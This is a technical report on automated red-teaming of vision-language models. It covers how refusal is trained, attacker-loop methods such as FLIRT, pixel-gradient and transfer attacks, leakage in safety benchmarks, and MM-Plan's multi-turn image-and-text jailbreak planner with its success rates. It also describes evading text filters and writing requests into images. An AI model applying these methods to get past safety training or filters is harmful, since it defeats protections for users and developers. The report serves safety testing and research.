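# Red-teaming vision-language models with joint image and text inputs

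## What is a vision-language model, and what does red-teaming it mean?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, it can answer a question about how large the tip was on a photographed restaurant bill. Developers train these models to refuse some requests. Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model break its safety rules, so that the developer can fix the weakness before someone exploits it. People did this by hand at first, and many still do. In automated red-teaming, one AI system creates the test cases, each usually an image paired with a text prompt, and another judges whether the model's answers are harmful.

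### How a picture reaches a language model

A VLM is built around a language model, which processes text as tokens. These are fragments of words, each represented as a long list of numbers. Most VLMs add two parts to handle images. A vision encoder, which is a neural network trained on images, divides the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers (a feature vector) for each. A projector then converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for text tokens. The language model processes them as additional tokens, together with the user's text, to generate its answer.

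The conversion can be as simple as a single matrix multiplication, H = W · Z, as in LLaVA, the open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Z holds the encoder's features for the image, W is a matrix of learned weights, and H is the resulting sequence of visual tokens, each as long as the vector for a word. Chen, Li and colleagues ran the main red-teaming experiments in *TRUST-VLM* (2025) on LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, which keeps the same layout with slightly better parts. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists these as a CLIP encoder that takes images 336 pixels wide in patches of 14 pixels (24 × 24 = 576 patches), a two-layer projector, and the language model Vicuna 1.5. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, credits most of LLaVA's ability to its training on conversations about images, many of which GPT-4 wrote, and little to its architecture.

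Larger models refine this design. The open model Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, and also feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Its developers first train only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and language model frozen. They then train all the parts together on about a trillion tokens.

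Researchers have not settled whether a VLM needs a separate encoder. Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch together with the rest of the model, and several recent VLMs drop the encoder and take in the image patches directly. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches using equal total compute. An encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one, while models without an encoder did worse on questions about images. A tester who only sends inputs and reads answers does not see these design differences. All the designs put the picture and the sentence into one stream of tokens, which matters for testing because it lets a picture carry part of a request.

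### How the model learns to refuse

Developers add safety training on top of these abilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. In constitutional training, a written list of principles guides the choice between answers. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) names both as methods that shape refusal in current models. A more direct method is fine-tuning, or further training, on harmful requests paired with refusals. This alone tends to make the model refuse too much, so developers mix in harmless requests with normal answers. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) used such a mixture and had the model itself generate the answers to the harmless requests.

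Refusal is therefore a learned behaviour, and the model still has the knowledge it withholds. *When Safety Overrides Vision* shows that a model may recognise what is in a picture and still decline to describe it. Refusal also varies with the form of the output. Shayegani and colleagues built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether they asked for a sentence or a mark on the image (a point or a box). Averaged over five VLMs, refusal was 31 to 59 percentage points lower, depending on the subject, when the request asked for a mark. The models had learned to refuse in words, but little of that carried over to marking images.

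The split between text and image matters more for red-teaming. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on 472 harmful intentions, using different combinations of text and picture. When the text was harmful, five of the ten refused more than 90% of the time regardless of the picture. When the text was a neutral question and a harmful picture supplied the subject, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across the models. When the picture instead contained the harmful request written out in words, the rates ranged from 62% to 100%, and were higher for every model. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on text, including text the model reads in an image. Some of the gap may arise because a photograph often shows what someone wants less clearly than a sentence does. Either way, a safety test that uses only written requests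 will miss something.

Adding an image can also make a model refuse more often. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank white image to 100 harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of the questions without the image and 63% with it. Its refusal rate on neutral instructions stayed at 2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate on the sensitive questions hardly changed, and three open models showed no effect. For some models, the mere presence of an attachment changes the answer, so anyone comparing a text-only test with an image-and-text test has to account for that before considering what the image contains.

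### Red-teaming and adversarial attacks

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace the term "red-teaming" to the US armed forces of the 1960s, where a "red team" modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a "blue team" represented the United States. The computer security field adopted the term to mean mapping a system's vulnerabilities as an adversary would see them. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues find that definition strikingly vague. It leaves open which flaws count, who should look for them, and what should happen to the findings.

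An adversarial attack is narrower than red-teaming. An attacker alters an input, often by making small changes to pixels or swapping words, until the model fails. One success is enough to show that the model can fail, and it is all a real attacker needs, but a red team that stops there has told the developer very little. Two hundred successful test cases that all rely on the same trick expose only one weakness, and fixing it may leave the next one untouched. Chen and colleagues similarly say that red-teaming may use adversarial attacks as tools, but that its goal is to explore the model's limits broadly so that the developer can improve it. They therefore want a red-teaming method to reveal real safety risks and to cover as many aspects of those risks as possible.

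Researchers don't all use the term the same way, though. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used framework for comparing such methods, uses "red teaming" only for a targeted search, where the tester optimises inputs until a model produces one specific type of output. That is closer to what Chen and colleagues would call an attack. HarmBench instead contrasts automated red-teaming, which builds test cases from scratch, with adversarial perturbation, which changes an existing input.

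Human testers do not automatically cover a wide range of areas. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises at AI companies and public events, and found that testers under time pressure kept returning to areas where harmful answers were easy to get. Harder areas may have gone completely untested. Rewarding an automated tester only for successes also favors the easy areas, and the tester can keep returning to them for longer than a person would.

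Red-teaming also differs from a static benchmark, which gives every model the same fixed set of test cases. *STAR* (2024) describes red-teaming as an adaptive complement to such benchmarks, since the tester can follow up on what the model does. *Reality Check* (2025) divides red-teaming into work done by experts, by members of the public, and by software that generates the test cases. The rest of this report covers red-teaming by software.

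### The parts of an automated test

An automated test of a VLM usually has five parts. The harm category sets the subject; Chen and colleagues use six categories (harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence). The attacker model, a language model, writes the test case. A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. The target model is the VLM under test. The judge, which can be a classifier, a general-purpose model or a person, decides whether the target's answer is harmful.

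As a harmless example of how they fit together, suppose a developer's rule is that the VLM must never explain how a conjuring trick works, and the category is "conjuring secrets".

1. The attacker model picks one trick in the category, say a coin that vanishes from a closed hand. It writes two things: a text prompt for the target model, and a caption that describes a picture to go with it.
2. The text-to-image model receives the caption and produces the picture, perhaps a hand, a coin and a sleeve.
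3. The testing program sends the picture and the text prompt to the target model together and stores the answer.
4. The judge reads the answer. If it gives the secret away, the program records a success, which here means that the target model failed, and moves on to another trick.
5. If the target model declined or changed the subject, the program can drop the test case, or it can use the answer to improve the next attempt.

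Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters as the attacker model and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium as the text-to-image model, and ran the program for 50 rounds per category. An answer counted as harmful if either of two classifiers, Llama Guard 2 or MD-Judge, flagged it. The choice of judge matters because every later figure depends on it. Feffer and colleagues point out that the classifiers in earlier automated tests were trained on existing collections of offensive dialogue, which cover only some kinds of offence. A harmful answer of a kind not represented in the judge's training data will count as a pass for the target model.

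The tester also has to show the attacker model what a useful test case looks like. Training the model for the job takes data and computing time. In-context learning, which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, needs less of both. The tester puts a few finished examples in the model's prompt and lets it continue the pattern. A prompt that lists three countries, each with its capital, and then names a fourth country will usually get the fourth capital, although nobody stated the task. The model's weights do not change, and the effect ends with the prompt. A tester can therefore use an existing language model and change its task by changing the examples. Chen and colleagues use eight examples, with a separate prompt for each harm category. The choice of examples matters a lot because they provide most of the attacker model's information about the task.

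### What the tester knows, and what surrounds the model

Security researchers sort tests by how much the tester knows about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines three levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Testers make this strong assumption mainly to find out how the system would hold up against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it queries and read the replies, as any customer could. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

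Chen and colleagues describe the tester's level of access inconsistently. They assume that the tester is the VLM's own developer, checking the model before its release. They refer to "black-box access" in their list of contributions, but call the setting "grey-box" in their threat model, defining it as one where the tester has no information about the model's architecture or parameters but can give it any input. They also write, in a passage on red-teaming in general, that it operates with full white-box access. Their method is black-box by NIST's definitions, since it needs only inputs and outputs. They seem to call it "grey" because their tester can switch off the filters around the model, which a customer cannot do. The label matters in practice because a developer with full access could use much more information than this method does, and an outsider with an ordinary account could run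 most of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could adopt it.

Readers also need to know about those filters before interpreting any result, because a commercial product is often more than a model. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 produces pictures, so it is not a VLM in the sense used here, but its safety documentation describes a typical arrangement. A separate monitoring model checks the input text and images, then checks the output before the user sees it, and can block either. For the later Images 2.5, OpenAI also describes analyzing the input image and prompt together, which could in principle catch a pair in which each looks harmless alone. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's practice, argues that red teams should test the whole system because that is what real attackers face.

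Testing the bare model shows what its safety training achieves alone, which a developer needs to know to retrain it, while testing the product shows what gets through to a user. Chen and colleagues left filters out of their main experiments, but they also tested GPT-4o, which they say has filters on both input and output, so a successful attack there had to get past both.

Failures are harder to interpret because a refusal from a hosted product may come from the model or from a filter, and the tester often cannot tell which. Zhang and colleagues checked this in one case by running the open model Gemma 3 12B on their own machines, without a filter, and sending the same requests to a commercial host's copy. Refusal rates differed by at most three percentage points. They also tested Qwen3-VL-8B without a filter, and its refusal rate on sensitive but harmless questions rose by about 30 percentage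 points when a blank image was attached. Those extra refusals came from the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model will get the same behavior.

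## What did tests that vary only the text or only the image do?

Current methods for testing VLMs grew out of work on text-only chatbots. Writing test cases by hand limited their number and variety, so in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write them. A year later, Amazon's FLIRT method added a loop in which each success shaped the next attempt. Other researchers kept the text fixed and altered the pixels of an image. These single-modality methods vary the text or the image but not both.

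### One language model questions another

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, both as the attacker and as the basis of the chatbot they tested. Their judge was a much smaller version of Gopher, trained to recognise offensive replies using conversations in which paid testers had tried to provoke a chatbot. The team wanted ordinary, well-formed questions because earlier search methods often produced gibberish that no user would type.

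They compared four ways of getting questions out of the attacker model:

- Zero-shot generation gives the attacker model a one-line prompt and no examples. It produced 500,000 different questions, mostly small talk about work, family and hobbies. Only 3.7% drew an offensive reply, but that still came to more than 18,000 failures.
- Few-shot generation puts five of those questions into the prompt as examples. The program picks each with a probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the judge's estimate that the reply was offensive and T is a setting called the temperature. At the team's value of T = 0.1, a question with r = 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1.
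- Supervised learning changes the attacker model's weights, by training it further on the zero-shot questions that had worked.
- Reinforcement learning starts from that trained model and rewards it for each question, with a larger reward the surer the judge is that the reply was offensive. A penalty, weighted by a number α, discourages it from drifting too far from its starting point.

The table gives the results and includes questions written by human testers for comparison. Self-BLEU measures how closely the wording of a question matches the most similar question in a sample of 1,000 others, so a lower score means more variety.

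| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
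| Human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

The success rate rises down the first six rows, while the questions become less varied. With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker model kept asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. This generator had the highest success rate, so a developer who looked only at that measure would choose it.

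The team largely avoided this trade-off when it used a 7-billion-parameter attacker model and lowered the few-shot temperature. Offensive replies rose from 4.3% (zero-shot) to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU rose only from 32.5 to 33.7. However, the share of questions that were themselves offensive also rose, from 4.8% to 36.1%, so at least part of the gain probably came from asking ruder questions. Asking such questions is a legitimate test, but it reveals less about how the chatbot treats a polite user.

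Human testers wrote offensive questions about 36% of the time, while the large attacker model never exceeded 20%. The two approaches found different failures. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human testers' dataset. Some failures suggested a specific fix. One offensive joke, for example, appeared 546 times in Gopher's training data. The team could also look for other kinds of failure by changing the judge. A simple text-matching program checked the replies to the same 500,000 questions and found 1,709 that copied at least 13 consecutive words from the training data.

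Later researchers focused on the repetition. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) described it as mode collapse, where a generator keeps exploiting a few patterns that work. To counter this, it started from a detailed list of risks and tested over several turns of conversation. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) kept reinforcement learning but aimed for attacks that were both varied and successful.

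### FLIRT: a loop without training

Perez and colleagues' few-shot method uses the judge's scores once, to choose examples from a finished pool. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *FLIRT*, kept updating the examples as the test ran. Their attacker model wrote text only, and their main targets were text-to-image models, so the picture was the output for the judge to inspect. In a test of a VLM it would be part of the input. (Researchers later extended FLIRT to images as a baseline for a newer method, FERRET.)

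People write a short instruction and four example prompts to start the loop. The attacker model, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, continues the pattern with a new prompt. The target model turns this prompt into a picture, and two image classifiers check it. If either classifies the picture as unsafe, the new prompt counts as a success and may replace one of the examples. The attacker model then writes another prompt from the updated set. It learns in context, so only the four examples carry over from one round to the next. Mehrabi and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each of three sets of starting examples.

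The rule for replacing them therefore matters a great deal. Mehrabi and colleagues tried four:

- First in, first out: the newest success joins the end of the queue and the oldest example leaves. After four successes none of the hand-written examples remain, and the prompts can drift away from the original aim.
- Last in, first out: only the top example changes. The others stay as people wrote them, which keeps the search on topic but limits what it can pick up.
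- Scoring: the new prompt goes in only if it improves the set as a whole.
- Scoring with last in, first out: only the top example can change, and only if the score improves. If nothing has changed for several rounds, the program replaces it anyway.

For the scoring rule, the program takes the current list of m examples and builds m more lists, each with the new prompt in a different place. It keeps whichever list X has the highest value of

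Score(X) = λ₁O₁(X) + λ₂O₂(X) + …

Each O is an objective, and each λ is the weight the tester gives it. One objective adds up the judges' scores for the examples. Another measures variety by adding up the differences in meaning between each pair of examples. A third favours prompts that a text filter would classify as harmless.

For example, a text chatbot might be tested on the developer's rule against explaining conjuring tricks. The list holds three prompts, about a card trick, a coin trick and a rope trick, which the judge scores at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. Each pair has a dissimilarity of 0.6. The attacker model then writes a second card prompt that scores 0.8 but has a dissimilarity of only 0.1 from the first. If only success counts, the new prompt replaces the coin prompt and the total rises from 2.1 to 2.4. If variety counts equally (a weight of 1), the old list scores 2.1 + 1.8 = 3.9 and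 the new one 2.4 + 1.3 = 3.7. The other two possible replacements also score below 3.9, so the program discards the new prompt. With these numbers, it would accept the new prompt if the weight on variety were below 0.6.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, and four versions of it with increasingly strong safety mechanisms. The table shows results for the plain model and the most protected one, using a scoring rule that counted only success. The last row is Perez and colleagues' few-shot method.

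| Rule | Plain model: unsafe pictures | Plain model: unique prompts | Most protected: unsafe pictures | Most protected: unique prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 54.2% | 40.3% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Last in, first out | 63.1% | 94.2% | 33.3% | 97.2% |
| Scoring | 85.2% | 57.1% | 41.0% | 88.8% |
| Scoring with last in, first out | 69.7% | 97.3% | 34.6% | 96.8% |
| Few-shot baseline | 33.6% | 97.8% | 14.1% | 98.0% |

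Every FLIRT rule beat the baseline, but the comparison is slightly unfair to the older method, which depends on a large pool to choose from. Perez and colleagues used a pool of 500,000 questions, while Mehrabi and colleagues gave the method 1,000 prompts. The result shows that FLIRT does better when prompts are limited, which was part of its purpose, but not how the two would compare if the tester could use a large pool.

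Two prompts that differ by one word both count as unique, so a figure of 97% unique prompts could still reflect a single strategy. Low figures are more informative. With a different attacker model, BLOOM, the scoring rule reached 86.6% success against a lightly protected model, but only 3.9% of the prompts were unique. When Mehrabi and colleagues added variety to the score, the prompts became more varied but fewer succeeded.

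Against the plain model, adding the harmless-looking objective cut the share of prompts that a toxicity classifier flagged from 82.7% to 6.7%. The success rate fell less, from 93.2% to 53.6%, so a text filter could miss many prompts that produce unsafe pictures.

FLIRT depends on accurate classifiers, so Mehrabi and colleagues tested how it performs when some of their verdicts are flipped at random. With 20% flipped, the scoring rule still succeeded 77.6% of the time. This suggests that FLIRT tolerates random errors, but real classifiers make systematic ones. If a classifier consistently labels some harmless kind of picture unsafe, the loop will keep producing that kind, and its measured success rate will be misleadingly high.

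The FLIRT paper also tests its method on a language model, with GPT-Neo as both attacker and target. The best rule drew toxic replies 52.4% of the time, against 9.9% for the few-shot baseline. GPT-Neo was not trained to refuse, so these results are weak evidence of how FLIRT would do against a modern chatbot.

### Changing the pixels and leaving the text alone

Image-only tests of this period mostly came from research on adversarial attacks. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) points out that these attacks often change an input too slightly for a person to notice. A tester keeps the question fixed and picks an answer that would count as a failure. A program then calculates the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would make that answer more likely. The program adjusts all the pixels accordingly and repeats the calculation, often hundreds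 of times.

Computing the gradient means working backwards through the model's layers, which requires its weights, so most of these tests are white-box. One partial exception is *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023), which reports success with access only to the vision encoder, which developers often take from a public model.

Attacks that work through small adjustments suit images better than text because pixel values, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini and Nasr (2023) found that the automated text attacks of the time often failed against safety-trained models, even where brute-force search showed that a successful input existed. Altered images easily misdirected multimodal models. They cautioned that a weak attack's failure is poor evidence that a model is safe, and guessed that better text attacks would work as well as the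 image attacks. Later that year, a method called GCG used gradients from open models to find strings of text that also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, although other researchers have disputed how general that result was.

### Do altered images work on other models?

An image made with one model's gradients transfers if it also works on other models. Transfer would let an outsider attack a closed product without its weights. Many expected images to transfer between VLMs because altered images had transferred well between image classifiers, as had GCG's text between chatbots.

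Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open VLMs. The images always worked on the model they were made against, usually in under 500 optimization steps, and a single image worked across many different harmful requests. On other models the images had little or no effect, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Making one image against eight models at once took no more steps than against one, but the image still didn't transfer to a ninth.

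They then tested cases where transfer should be easier. They started with models that had identical weights and trained some of them on extra data. An image made on the model without the extra training raised the others' harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made on. More training on the same data also gradually weakened the effect. Transfer was strong only when they made the image using eight models very similar to the target, and even then it failed against a version whose projector had gone through a separate training stage. They had no exact definition of "very similar", and they did not claim that transfer was impossible.

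Schaeffer and colleagues' results contradicted an earlier claim of successful transfer by Niu and colleagues. Niu and colleagues had counted any answer that didn't open with a stock refusal as a success, so nonsense could count. They also didn't report a success rate without the altered image. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent the text from a published example of transfer to the same model with no image, they got almost the same harmful answer.

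Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that text attacks transfer between models and image attacks don't because of where the change enters the model. Two networks can give identical outputs for every input even though their internal representations are rotated relative to each other. Any change to the input then affects both equally, but a change made directly to the representation follows a direction that is meaningful only in the first network. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of the original. With 4,096 dimensions, that is just over 1%, and the effect is as likely to be in the opposite direction as in the intended one.

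On this account, text is a VLM's real input, while an image acts more like a direct change to its internal state, because the projector feeds it in as vectors. To test this, Gupta and colleagues optimised text against pairs of VLMs and tried it on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and were generally higher when the target had the same language model, so text can transfer, but not reliably. They also got images to transfer between VLMs whose representations were closely aligned, as the theory predicts.

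Other researchers report more success with transfer between models. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, report that images made on several models worked on architectures they had not used. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, claim strong transfer from a single model to others, including models from different families. The title of *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) claims high transferability to frontier models. If these results hold up, either separately trained VLMs are more alike inside than the 2024 failures suggested, or Gupta and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. Developers would be unwise to treat poor transfer as a defence.

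Transfer matters less to developers testing their own models, because they already have the weights. The bigger limitation for them is that an optimised image shows what a skilled attacker could do, but very few ordinary users will upload one.

### What each kind leaves untested

Text-only tests can be run on a VLM unchanged, and they give useful information about how it refuses written requests. They don't cover requests where the picture supplies the subject, and the models that Li and colleagues tested varied widely in how often they refused those. A model could pass every question generated by Perez and colleagues' method or FLIRT and still refuse very few requests of this kind.

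In pixel tests, the tester mostly treats the image as a set of numbers to adjust and leaves the wording of the question fixed. The picture need not show anything relevant to the question. Such a test can show that some image makes the model fail, but not whether an ordinary photograph would do the same or whether rewording the question would change the answer.

To test the conjuring rule, a text-only tester would try hundreds of ways of asking how the coin vanishes. A tester who varies only the image would keep one question and adjust the image's pixels until the model answered. Neither would pair a photograph of a half-open hand with a question about what the fingers are doing, then change both when the model refused.

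## What does varying the image and the text together add?

Varying the image and the text together can produce test cases whose meaning depends on both. But a picture attached to a question may add nothing, or it may contain the whole request by itself. To interpret a joint test, a reader has to know what each part contributed.

### Four ways to pair an image with a text

With the rule against explaining conjuring tricks, a tester could pair the two in four ways:

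- The image repeats what the text says. The text asks how a magician makes a coin vanish, and the picture shows a magician holding a coin. The model can refuse on the text alone.
- The image carries the request, and the text is harmless. The question appears as writing in the picture, and the text only refers the model to it. A filter that reads only the text finds nothing wrong.
- Each part is harmless, but the combination is not. The picture shows a magician's closed hand, and the text asks where the coin has gone.
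- The harm depends on reasoning about what the image shows. The picture is an unlabelled drawing of a stage cabinet, cut away to show the inside, and the text asks how the parts work together.

Captions show that the closed hand and the cabinet are different kinds of test. The caption "A magician's closed hand" gives a text-only model all it needs, because the model learned the secret in training. A one-line caption of the cabinet leaves out the secret, which is how the panels fit together.

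### How often does the text give the harm away?

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *VLSBench* that most image-and-text safety benchmarks contain pairs where the image only repeats the text. They call this visual safety information leakage. They count a pair as leaking if a judge J calls it unsafe both with and without the image, so that J(T, I) = J(T), where T is the text and I the image.

The classifier Llama Guard 3 Vision, used as the judge on four benchmarks, flagged between 31% and 91% of the image-text pairs as unsafe, depending on the benchmark. In nearly all of these pairs, it also flagged the text alone as unsafe. The exceptions made up less than 1% of each benchmark.

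A training experiment supports the objection. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 initially gave safe answers to 51% of the prompts in the SafeBench benchmark and 25% of those in VLSafe. Fine-tuning it on text alone raised these figures to 96% and nearly 100%, about as high as training on image-text pairs did. A model can therefore score well on these benchmarks without any safety training on images.

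The judge's figures are weaker evidence than they look because they count only the pairs it flagged. The judge flagged 34 of the 110 pairs in HarmBench's image set, and the text alone was enough in 33 of those. The comparison excludes the other 76 pairs, including any whose harm the judge missed because it lay in the combination of image and text. A judge that is poor at combining the two will therefore find leakage in almost every pair it flags.

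### Pairs that need both parts

Hu and colleagues responded by building 2,241 image-text pairs without this leakage. AI models drafted harmful questions to go with generated or existing pictures, and GPT-4o rewrote the questions so they no longer revealed the risky content. Automatic filters and a manual check then removed pairs that still leaked, did not match or were no longer harmful.

On these pairs, text-only fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5's share of safe answers from 6.6% to only 14.0%, while training on image-text pairs raised it to between 21.3% and 35.5%, depending on the method. Hu and colleagues conclude that safety training needs images when the text doesn't reveal the risk. Their results for Qwen2-VL-7B are less clear-cut because text-only training produced most of the improvement, raising the share from 13.8% to 67.4%, while training with images reached 78.4%.

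A low score on VLSBench is also hard to interpret. An answer counts as safe if the model refuses or warns the user, and as unsafe if it responds directly without addressing the danger. On a sample of 200 pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B gave safe answers 16.0% of the time with the image and 29.5% without it. For InternVL2.5-8B, another open model, the rates were 17.0% with the image and 12.5% without it. A model that isn't given the image cannot tell that the pair is dangerous, so its failures cannot come from a willingness to help with what the image shows. Some failures with the image may also come from overlooking the danger.

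Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) wrote the test cases in *MSTS* by hand. They chose 40 hazards and wrote five cases for each. Every case combines a short phrase containing a word such as "this" or "them" with a photograph showing what the word refers to. One case is about eating "this", with a photograph of dishwasher tablets. Each phrase appears in two prompts, one asking for advice and the other stating an intention, which makes 400 prompts. The prompts are deliberately blunt because the imagined user is either vulnerable or malicious, but not sophisticated.

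Ten VLMs from 2024 answered the prompts, and at least two people labelled each of the 4,000 answers. An answer counted as unsafe only if it clearly supported the dangerous act. The worst open model, xGen-MM, gave unsafe answers to 14.0% of the prompts, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o and 0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In many of the safe answers, the model showed no sign of understanding the danger. It misread the picture, described it, or asked what the user meant. These answers, which Röttger and colleagues call "safe by accident", made up 28.5% of the open models' answers on average. A more capable model would understand more of the prompts, and might then refuse them or give more harmful answers.

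When a model misses the danger, MSTS usually counts its answer as safe, while VLSBench counts it as unsafe if the model responds directly. This difference probably explains part of the gap between GPT-4o's rates of unsafe answers, which are 1.0% on MSTS and 78.6% on VLSBench. VLSBench's subtler questions probably explain some of the rest.

Röttger and colleagues also tested eight automatic judges against the human labels. Llama Guard 3 Vision, the classifier that Hu and colleagues used to look for leakage, caught only 20% of the unsafe answers. Judging an answer is a different task from judging an input, but this result adds to the doubt about how much harm the classifier misses in image-text pairs.

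### The same request in words and in pictures

A pair can need both of its parts without being any harder for the model to refuse than an ordinary sentence. To check this, Röttger and colleagues wrote a text-only equivalent of every prompt, naming the object that the photograph had shown. They ran these on two models:

| Model | Unsafe, with image | Unsafe, text only | Safe by accident, with image | Safe by accident, text only |
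|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2.6 | 7.3% | 2.5% | 9.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

MiniCPM-2.6, a small open model, gave about 29 unsafe answers when part of the meaning was in a picture and about 10 when it was all in text. GPT-4o was equally safe in both cases. Both models understood the text versions better. With one answer sampled per prompt, the difference for MiniCPM-2.6 is suggestive but small.

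Results on newer models are mixed. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, disguised harmful requests in several ways and compared visual and textual versions of each disguise on up to six VLMs. They counted an attack as successful if any of several attempts worked. When the requests were hidden in a code that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to decipher, 40.9% of the visual versions succeeded, compared with 10.7% of the textual ones. With riddles, 13.8% of the visual versions and 39.6% of the textual ones succeeded. Over all 23 comparisons, the visual version did better in 11 and the textual version in 12.

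Azulay and colleagues attribute the riddle result to ambiguity, because models misunderstood the visual riddles more often. A picture can thus raise the success rate by making a request harder to recognise as harmful, but also lower it by making the request harder to understand. The results do not support a general rule that pictures get past safety training more easily than words.

### When the answer is in the picture

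In MSTS, a word or two can replace each photograph, so a text-only equivalent is possible. In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) study images that are hard to replace with a description. They call an image a wrapper if it merely carries a harmful instruction, for example as written text. The image is the basis of the harm if the model has to reason about what it shows, such as how the parts in a diagram connect.

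Their definition of a "visual exclusivity" test case has three conditions:

- A text-only model almost never gives the harmful answer from the text, however the tester rephrases it.
- A capable VLM that also receives the image gives it much more often.
- A text-only model still almost never gives it when a description of the image, up to 512 tokens long, accompanies the text.

The length limit is somewhat arbitrary, since a long enough description could replace some of the diagrams.

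Zhang and colleagues collected 440 such test cases in 15 categories and called the set VE-Safety. The images are real diagrams, floor plans, chemical formulas and medical pictures. To check the conditions, the researchers sent all 440 texts to Claude 4.5 Sonnet without the images, and none succeeded. Adding captions written by the same model did not help either.

The check would be more convincing with a model that refuses less. Even with the images, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the harmful answer to only 8.4% of direct requests, so some of the zeros may be due to refusals rather than missing information. The scoring rule in the main experiments also requires details from the image. If the check used the same rule, a text-only answer would have had little chance of passing.

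Zhang and colleagues built MM-Plan to exploit these cases. Its attacker model, Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, takes the image and the goal as input and plans the entire conversation, up to ten turns, in advance. For each turn, the plan specifies a text and whether to crop the image, cover or blur part of it, or leave it unchanged. A program then carries out the plan on the target model, and a judge scores the conversation.

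The attacker model learns by reinforcement learning on 80 training cases. For each case it writes four plans, and every valid plan receives the reward

R = success + progress − 0.1 × (turns used ÷ turns allowed) − 0.5 × drift

Judges score success and progress between 0 and 1, and drift is 1 if the conversation has strayed from the goal and 0 otherwise. Training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

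The table shows attack success rates on the 320 cases kept for testing. The third row gives the highest rate that any of four earlier methods achieved on each model.

| Method | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request with the image | 8.4% | 0.6% | 9.7% | 11.9% |
| Planner without training | 9.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 22.5% |
| Best earlier method | 24.4% | 3.1% | 15.9% | 33.8% |
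| MM-Plan | 46.3% | 13.8% | 43.8% | 54.4% |

Every row starts from the same images, so the large gap between the first and last rows measures what the trained planner adds, not how much more dangerous a diagram is than a sentence. The MM-Plan figures also include the effect of a wrapper technique, because the program writes the final request into an image by default. Without that step, the rate falls to 41.3% on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 53.1% on Qwen3-VL-8B, so most of the effect remains.

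### How to isolate a joint effect

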